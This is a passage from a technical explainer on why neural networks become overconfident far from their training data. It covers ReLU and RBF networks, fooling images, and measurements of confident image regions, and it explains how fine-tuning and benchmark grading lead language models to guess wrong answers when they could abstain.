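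That result concerns regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, and it depends on how training picks the weights. Ziomek and colleagues showed that some networks with layer norms can fit the training data equally well with weights that give arbitrarily large outputs. In a classifier, a bounded gap between logits can still be large. If the gap levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 99.995%. Adding a layer norm can therefore stop the theorem from applying to a classifier without making the classifier any less confident in practice.

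Other changes target confidence directly. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces single weight values with an approximate Gaussian distribution. The spread of the logit gap then grows as fast as the gap itself with distance from the training data, which keeps the confidence from reaching 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves a guarantee for networks with an extra class, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves one for a classifier joined to a separate detector of off-distribution inputs.

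### How far noise has to go

The theorem does not give the scaling factor needed for high confidence, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They generated 10,000 images of uniform noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and multiplied each image by the smallest factor that brought a normally trained network to 99.9% confidence. They also clipped the scaled images, setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

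| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The clipping matters because the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Its proof requires a ray to go on forever, but a pixel cannot be brighter than full white, so the ray soon leaves the set of valid images. The second column shows that the construction still produces valid but meaningless images that the network classifies confidently. These images are no longer typical noise. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 (about 88% of them) becomes 1, so the image is mostly white with darker specks. The test shows that such images exist and are easy to make, but it does not measure how common they are among valid images.

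Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, objected to using inputs with magnified values as the standard example of inputs far from the training data. An unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the usual range, and it often produces weaker features and lower confidence than a familiar one.

### Units that fade with distance

RBF networks behave in the opposite way. Each unit stores a point $x_l$ and outputs $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, which is 1 at the stored point and falls towards zero as the input moves away. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. Each logit is a weighted sum of these outputs:

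$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from all the stored points, every term is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest stored point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $A$ be the largest of these totals. No two logits can then differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

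$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

Suppose there are ten classes, with $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$. A unit's output drops to 37% of its maximum at a distance of 1. At a distance of 2.64 from the nearest stored point, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%, and at 3.04 the range narrows to between 9.9% and 10.1%.

Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar near the data. Under the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of only 1.2% on the mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A softmax over ten digits could not give such a low confidence, because its largest probability is always at least 10%. Their formula for a shallow RBF network scores each class separately, with an output near 1 only close to that class's stored point,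 so all ten outputs can be near zero at once, which in effect means "none of these". The theorem's $1/K$ comes from a different design.

The same fading makes RBF units bad at recognising variations. A digit shifted by a few pixels looks the same to a person but can be far from the stored point in Euclidean distance. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a trade-off. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it accepts most real examples but also a lot of nonsense. An RBF unit rejects the nonsense but misses many real examples. Stacking RBF units in layers might recover some of the lost flexibility, but deep RBF networks have proved hard to train.

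### Noise and fooling images

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran their noise test on classifiers other than the MNIST maxout network. They again counted an error whenever the classifier gave any class a probability above one half.

| Classifier | Noise for | Error rate | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
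| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The RBF result fits the theory well. The order of the other models fits it less well, since the only exactly linear model in the table is less overconfident than the maxout networks. Linearity makes confidence grow with distance, but the size of the slopes determines how fast, and the deeper networks seem to have had steeper slopes. Giving each class a separate output also reduced overconfidence, presumably because such outputs need not sum to 1.

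The noise also went well outside the range of real images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Its pixel values were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only about a third fell in that range. A typical sample had a Euclidean norm of about 28, which is the maximum for a valid MNIST image and is reached only when every pixel is white. So the MNIST rows partly test the theorem's case, in which inputs are both meaningless and large.

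The errors were spread very unevenly across the classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors on noise were labelled as fives and none as eights. On CIFAR-10, about half were labelled as frogs, and five of the ten classes never appeared. To make the network predict a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues moved the noise a single step along the input gradient for that class. On CIFAR-10, this worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, and in 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

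Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images that a network would confidently assign to a chosen class. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new image whenever it scores higher for some class than any image found so far. In one version, every pixel changed independently, so the results looked like static. In the other, a small network generated the image from the pixel coordinates, which produced symmetric, repeating patterns.

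On MNIST, both the static and the patterned images quickly reached 99.99% confidence for every digit. On ImageNet, the static images reached a median confidence of 21.59% across the thousand classes after 20,000 generations, and only 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the chosen class's probability. This produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

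Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was unnecessary because simple noise also fools networks, though they allowed that ImageNet might be an exception. The results support that reservation. But the dot-product argument does predict the contrast between random mutation and gradient ascent, since random changes mostly cancel out.

Distance from the data does not explain why the patterned images fooled the networks more effectively than static did. Many of the patterned images contained features typical of the class, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water in the "starfish", or red stitching on white in the "baseball". When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, the confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the networks rely more on local features than on an object's overall structure. Other networks partly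 shared these features. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved for one of them, although both were at least 99% confident on only 6%.

One explanation is that a classifier only has to separate the training classes. It can therefore assign a huge region of the input space to a class whose examples occupy very little of it. The classifier then gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region, even if the image looks nothing like the examples.

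### How much of image space is confident

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how large these parts are. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all valid images to which a network assigns that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they started from uniform noise and used gradient ascent to increase the log-probability of the class. They clipped the pixels to the valid range after each step and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times per class.

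Then they estimated the dimension of the set from the samples. In the strict sense, the answer is always the full 3,072 for CIFAR-10, because any image with a probability above 0.9 can change slightly in every direction and stay above 0.9. Their main measure, the participation ratio, asks instead how evenly the samples spread over the different directions. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the main axes of the samples, it is

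$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$, and a single nonzero variance gives 1.

For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For CLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, it was over 135,000 both for sensible descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

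Dimensions were much lower for networks that resist attacks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples still looked like noise, but people could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer in a few classes with the lowest dimensions, between about 80 and 140.

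One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the set of images a network confidently calls "cat" has high dimension. If the set extends in nearly every direction, it should pass close to any given picture of a dog. A toy model illustrates this by treating the set as an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds $1/6$ to its average squared distance from a random image. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance was about 500 for a thin, low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

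### Dimension as a cause

The toy model makes the idea plausible, but the set is still too far away for an attacker to reach. The attacks on the leaderboard may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the squared length of the change is at most $3{,}072 \times (8/255)^2$, or about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away as the largest allowed change can reach, measured in ordinary, not squared, distance. The distance also depends on the ellipsoid's size and position, and Salvatore and colleagues acknowledged that dimension alone does not determine it.

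For a two-class linear classifier, the confident set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it extends in every direction whether the boundary is close to the real images or far from them. For example, on Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images, the confident set has thousands of dimensions by any reasonable measure, yet the classifier has no adversarial examples.

The measurement for ordinary networks also has a problem, because pure noise would give almost the same result. A million samples of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about $3{,}072 / (1 + 3{,}072/10^6)$, or 3,063, compared with 3,060 for a normally trained network. The network's samples had probably hardly moved from their starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the samples moved, and the distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest dimensions.

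So the figure of 3,060 mostly reflects the starting noise. It does show that a tiny, well-chosen change is enough to make the network confidently assign almost any noise image to any class. This finding is important, but it is the same kind of fragility as an adversarial example, starting from noise. The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy is then partly a correlation between two measures of the same property. Gradient ascent has to travel further on a robust network, which leaves more of the network's structure in the samples and lowers their dimension.

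Salvatore and colleagues checked whether the result was specific to noise by also starting from real images of other classes. The distances were slightly smaller and closely followed those from noise across the networks. This strengthens the link between the two kinds of fragility, but it does not separate dimension from fragility, because attacks exploit the distance to the confident set.

An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a different method and found a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers took random flat slices through the space of images and searched each slice for a point where a chosen class had a probability of at least 50%. The more dimensions the set of such points has, the fewer the slice needs to hit it, just as a line and a plane usually meet in three-dimensional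 space because $1 + 2 = 3$. If 50-dimensional slices reliably hit the set, it has about $3{,}072 - 50 = 3{,}022$ dimensions. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, they found more than 3,000 dimensions for every class, so the high numbers do not depend on starting from noise.

But in their comparison, higher dimension was associated with better performance. The dimension rose with the width of the network and the amount of training data, and it was lower for networks trained on random labels. Networks with higher dimensions were also more robust to random noise and to the 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, in a standard test. The one exception was averaging several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

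These findings do not strictly contradict those of 2026, because resistance to blur is different from resistance to an attacker, and the two studies measured dimension differently. But they show that the sign of the correlation depends on which networks one compares. Most of the robust networks on the leaderboard were trained on perturbed images, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low dimension. A direct test would be to train for low dimension without using perturbed images and see whether robust accuracy rises.

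## When unfamiliar inputs lower a model's confidence instead

Classifiers usually become less confident on the unfamiliar inputs they meet in ordinary use, such as a sketch instead of a photograph, a blurred face, or a skin lesion photographed in another country. Most of the meaningless images that produced extreme confidence, by contrast, either had unusually large pixel values or were found by a deliberate search. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel observed in 2016 that classifiers tend to give lower softmax probabilities to off-distribution inputs than to familiar ones, which makes a low probability a surprisingly good sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed more generally that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions drift towards the answer it would give if it had to ignore its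 input.

### The best constant answer

Suppose a network had to return the same output $c$ for every input. The best choice would be the one with the lowest average loss on the $N$ training labels $y_i$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i).$$

With the cross-entropy loss, the best constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so each gets 10%. With a squared-error loss, the best constant answer is the average training label. Some networks predict both a number and a standard deviation that expresses their uncertainty. If such a network estimates ages, and the training ages average 33 with a standard deviation of 20, the best constant answer is those same two values.

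When a classifier drifts towards the best constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, its confidence falls only if no class dominates the training data. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set show healthy patients, the best constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence. A network that drifts towards this answer on unfamiliar scans becomes confident that the patients are healthy.

### Eight datasets

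Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data in a known way.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches, and renditions in other styles |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
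| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace (faces labelled with ages) | Blurred faces |

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability with which this classifier correctly assigned the test inputs to the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They acknowledged that the score can mislead. A test set of only black dogs would be easy to tell from a training set of dogs of various colours, yet a network trained on that set might classify the black dogs very well.

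For classifiers, they measured the distance between a prediction $p$ and the best constant answer $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two agree. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly has a distance of 2.22. At 50% for the top class, the distance is 0.51. They computed this for each input and averaged over the test set.

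The distance fell as the unfamiliarity score rose. The trend held for images and text, for convolutional networks and transformers (the type of network behind language models), and for three different loss functions. In the networks that predict a standard deviation, the predicted value grew with unfamiliarity, towards the large value of the best constant answer. This result matters most for the interpretation because if unfamiliar inputs simply made all of a network's outputs smaller, a classifier's confidence would also fall, but the predicted standard deviation would not grow.

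One of the eight tests provides weaker evidence than it appears to. To amplify the shift in the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone could have produced part of the drift.

The results are also averages over whole test sets, so individual inputs can still receive high confidence, such as the garments that Valdenegro-Toro's digit classifier labelled with very little uncertainty. A classifier can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls. If blurring lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% and confidence from 96% to 75%, the gap between them widens from 1 percentage point to 25.

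### Why the constants take over

A layer multiplies the features $\phi$ it receives by its weight matrix $W$ and adds constants. Kang and colleagues found that trained weight matrices respond mainly to a small set of directions, and that the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie along them less, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The next layer then receives smaller features, which also lie less along the directions to which its own weights respond.

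The effect compounds across layers. Suppose each of four layers halves the length of an unfamiliar image's features relative to those of a familiar image. After the last layer, its features are a sixteenth as long. If the familiar image produces a gap of 8 between two logits, the unfamiliar one produces a gap of 0.5, and confidence drops from 99.97% to 62%. The constants' contribution doesn't shrink, so they increasingly determine the output.

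Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. In the later layers, $W\phi$ shrank steadily as the rotation or noise increased, and the share of $\phi$ that lay along the weights' main directions also fell. When they set the signal entering a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the network's output came close to the best constant answer. They found the same pattern in a 50-layer ImageNet network tested on sketches and other renditions.

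They also proved part of the explanation for a simplified case, a deep ReLU network without bias terms that separates two classes and learns by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that this kind of training tends to produce weight matrices that respond to few directions. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, each layer comes close to responding to only one direction. They proved that if the features of unfamiliar inputs mostly miss this direction at any layer, the network's final output is small on average. They did not prove that the features do miss it, but the measurements support this hypothesis for the shifts tested.

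The proof that the constants match the best constant answer also requires the few training points closest to the decision boundary to have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set. This is because, if the network adds one constant at the end, training makes that constant proportional to the sum of those points' labels, which are +1 or −1.

### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with the fast gradient sign method. By their score, the attacked digits were less familiar than ordinary ones, but the predictions moved away from the best constant answer and the features were larger at every layer. The researchers suggested that the attack aligns features more closely with the weights, as expected from the dot-product argument.

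The drift can fail even without an attacker. When Kang and colleagues blurred the UTKFace photographs, the age predictions moved towards the best constant answer. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the predictions moved away from it, towards higher ages. They guessed that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input lowers confidence only if its new content does not resemble something the network uses, which is hard to tell in advance.

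### How both results can be true

The far-away theorem keeps an input's direction and increases its length without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs of ordinary size. Their own theorem assumes that no input is longer than 1. In the network it describes, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by the same number:

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x).$$

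Poor alignment with the weights delays the growth in confidence as an input is scaled up, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the logit gap is 5 for a familiar input of length 1 and 0.05 for an unfamiliar one of the same length. The model's confidence is then 99.3% on the familiar input and 51% on the unfamiliar one. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 100 raises its gap to 5 and its confidence to 99.3%.

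Which result matters more in practice depends on the data. Unfamiliar photographs differ from the training photographs mainly in content, but a sensor reading can be a thousand times too large, and in that case the theorem about inputs far from the training data is more relevant.

Ziomek and colleagues also offered a reconciliation, based on their theory of infinitely wide networks. They suggested that when inputs have very many dimensions, a ReLU network's output changes little until the inputs become quite large, and that most off-distribution inputs may lie within this range. They added that their proof of unlimited growth applies only when the training inputs all point in broadly similar directions, which they considered very unlikely in high dimensions. That is true of random vectors but not of photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1. Because these values are never negative, any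 two photographs point in broadly similar directions unless someone subtracts the average first.

### What normalisation changes

Unlike layer norm, the related batch normalisation does not stop the growth described in the far-away theorem. After training, it rescales each feature using an average and standard deviation stored during training. This amounts to multiplying by fixed numbers and adding constants, so the network is still piecewise linear.

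Layer norm and batch normalisation don't seem to affect the drift towards the constant answer much. Kang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with layer norm, with batch normalisation and with neither, and found similar trends in all of them. Features can shrink even in a network that keeps rescaling them, because layer norm fixes only the overall length of a feature vector $\phi$. If $\phi$ points in a direction that the next weights $W$ map close to zero, $W\phi$ is still small.

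Ziomek and colleagues tested whether networks with bounded outputs are also more accurate. They trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and then tested them on larger ones. With a layer norm anywhere in the network, predictions explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% without one. On new proteins of familiar size, the two did about equally well (roughly 60% and 58%). Layer norm also improved age estimates for people from ethnic groups that were missing from the training data.

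Ziomek and colleagues' theorem does not show that predictions return to the training average, so a bounded output is not necessarily a cautious one. They did not claim that layer norm solves extrapolation, and they noted that continuing a linear trend is sometimes right.

### Making "abstain" the constant answer

If predictions drift towards the best constant answer, engineers can try to choose a loss that makes this answer safe. Kang and colleagues let a CIFAR-10 model abstain from classifying an image. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. They trained the network to predict the points for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. Picking the same class for every image would earn $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain.

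The model abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier under the same rules never abstained, because none of its training labels was "abstain". Across four datasets, the two approaches earned similar scores on familiar images, but the model that predicted points outscored the classifier by more as the images became less familiar, even though it had never trained on unfamiliar images.

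### Blind guesses in language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, using the same softmax function as an image classifier. The far-away theorem is barely relevant to it, because a prompt consists of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up. The drift towards a constant answer is more relevant, but developers train language models in two stages. They first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples or rewards that shape how it responds.

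Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning sets a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. Some fine-tuning questions concern things the model did not learn in pretraining. The model cannot easily fit the right answers to these questions, but it can lower its loss by learning which kinds of answer go with them. Kang and colleagues called this a "blind guess" and expected the model to fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

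In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on two sets of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both resulting models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

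They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model did on it, so the drop in accuracy is unsurprising. The informative result is that the fine-tuning data determined which wrong answers the model gave.

One experiment compared three kinds of fine-tuning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" examples, but they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions. It abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar, so the examples of abstaining helped only when they were paired with questions the model hadn't learned to answer.

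A further experiment used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns higher rewards. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0. The average reward for guessing explains both outcomes on MMLU, where a random guess among four letters earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

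### Errors on ordinary questions

A question can be ordinary in form even if the model never learned the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible false statements like these are called hallucinations.

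They showed that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Their argument compares writing a statement with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. One can turn any language model into a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, then

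$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures one form of miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues argued that pretraining keeps it small. The fraction is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If nothing in the training text reveals a person's birthday, a judge can do little better than chance, so the bound implies that nearly every date the model produces is wrong.

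For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training text. When that share is high, many other facts probably do not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be poorly calibrated as a model of its training text, which pretraining discourages.

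So a hallucination need not involve high confidence in the sense used so far. A model with no information about a birthday might give each date a probability of about 0.3%, which is close to the best constant answer for birthdays and perfectly calibrated. But it has to reply with one date, and "03-07" looks the same whether its probability was 0.3% or 99%. The reply is overconfident because its wording doesn't show the model's uncertainty, and lowering the probabilities alone would not change that.

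Fine-tuning could teach models to express this uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argued that it often does the opposite because of how developers grade models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right beats abstaining. They proposed that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

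$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.8$, the penalty is 4 points, the same as in the image experiment above.

Human preferences may add to overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings makes the model favour such answers too.

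### Measurements on recent models

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%.

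Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on Artificial Analysis' earlier question set, so it answered 24% wrongly and again left about 9% without a full answer.

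The share of wrong answers has thus fallen a great deal since 2025, but for these models this is mostly because they know more. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Whether a model abstains is largely separate from how much it knows. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of only 4%. Their lower net scores mean they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, so Fable 5.2 gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to have learned nearly as many facts as the largest models.

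A newer version of a model can abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported this for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to outside sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions and then gave them a chance to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong. But the difference can be small in absolute terms. On 500 hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash abstained on only 19.3% of those it had answered wrongly, compared with 6.8% of those it had answered correctly.

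### Which errors come from extrapolation

Kalai and colleagues treated unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, which may lead some models to answer it wrongly. However, it is hard to establish that unfamiliarity caused a particular error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", giving 2 or 3 instead of 1, and the question looks unusual enough that unfamiliarity could be the cause. Kalai and colleagues concluded that the model was probably just poor at the task, because DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

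Some errors are failures to retrieve facts that the model learned from its training data. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning.

Rare and invented concepts are a better test of unfamiliarity. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist, so any description they gave was fabricated. The models behaved much as they did with real but rare concepts, on which language models are known to hallucinate most. Unfamiliar content therefore makes errors more likely, as the work on images would suggest.

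The unfamiliarity of a question does not by itself determine whether a model guesses or abstains. In Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, changing only the reward for abstaining, with the same pretrained model and questions, turned guesses into abstentions. At least in that small model, then, the reward caused the guessing, not the unfamiliarity of the questions. No comparable experiment on the largest models measures how much of their guessing comes from grading.

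## Why nearly linear networks are easier to train

Gradient descent can adjust a weight only if the loss responds to it, and in a deep network that response has to pass through every later layer. Take a chain of layers with one unit each, where unit $l$ computes $a_l = w_l h_{l-1}$ and outputs $h_l = \phi(a_l)$. The chain rule gives the slope of the last output with respect to the first unit's sum:

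$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial a_1} = \phi'(a_1)\prod_{l=2}^{L} w_l\,\phi'(a_l).$$

Every layer multiplies the gradient by the slope of its unit. The older sigmoid unit outputs $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and its slope, $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, is at most $1/4$. Ignoring the weights, ten such layers scale the gradient by at most $(1/4)^{10}$, about one millionth. Larger weights can offset this shrinkage, known as the vanishing gradient problem, but they also push the weighted sum $a$ towards the sigmoid's flat ends, where the slope is much smaller (only 0.007 at $a = 5$).

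In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), de Alfaro trained seven-layer networks on MNIST. The ReLU network reached 98.1% accuracy and the sigmoid network 11.2%, barely better than guessing. The two networks used different losses, so the difference in units may not explain the whole gap.

Goodfellow and colleagues described ReLUs, maxout units and LSTMs as deliberately linear designs. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so it passes the gradient on unchanged. A maxout unit passes the gradient through whichever of its linear functions is largest. An LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, multiplies its memory at each step by a number between 0 and 1 and then adds new content. If that number is 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. Residual connections, which became common later, add a layer's input to its output, so that $h_l = h_{l-1}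 + F(h_{l-1})$. The slope is $1 + F'$, so the gradient gets through even where $F$ is flat.

The same chain also affects stability. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of a logit $z$ with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. The gradients for that layer's weights $W_1$ and for the input $x$ are

$$\nabla_{W_1} z = \delta\, x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x z = W_1^\top \delta .$$

If $\delta$ vanishes, the first layer cannot learn, and small changes to the input have almost no effect on the logit. The trade-off therefore has a real mechanism. But the two equations describe a single moment of training, so they allow a network to have a large $\delta$ while it learns and a small one near the data once it has finished.

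### Why RBF units learn slowly

This problem is worse for an RBF unit. At a distance $r$ from its stored point, the unit outputs $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and the slope of this output as the stored point moves towards the input is $2\gamma r e^{-\gamma r^2}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $r = 5$, the output is about $10^{-11}$ and the slope about $10^{-10}$. The flatness that keeps an RBF network's confidence low far from the data also leaves such a unit with almost no gradient to learn from.

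A wider unit is easier to train: with $\gamma = 0.04$, its slope at a distance of 5 is 0.15, a billion times that of the narrow unit. However, its output falls to 1% only at a distance of 10.7, compared with 2.1 for the narrow unit, so it is less effective at preventing overconfidence away from the training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried quadratic units and deep RBF networks, but every model that could resist the attack kept a high training error under stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

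This is weak evidence for a general law. They did not report the number or size of the models, the training errors or the learning rates. A high training error rules out overfitting as the explanation, but it does not show whether the optimiser failed to find a good solution or the networks could not represent one. They also worked before batch normalisation and residual connections were available.

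### Training with a false gradient

De Alfaro wrote the 2018 paper as a reply to the 2014 conjecture, and its main experiment separates the two explanations. Its units compute

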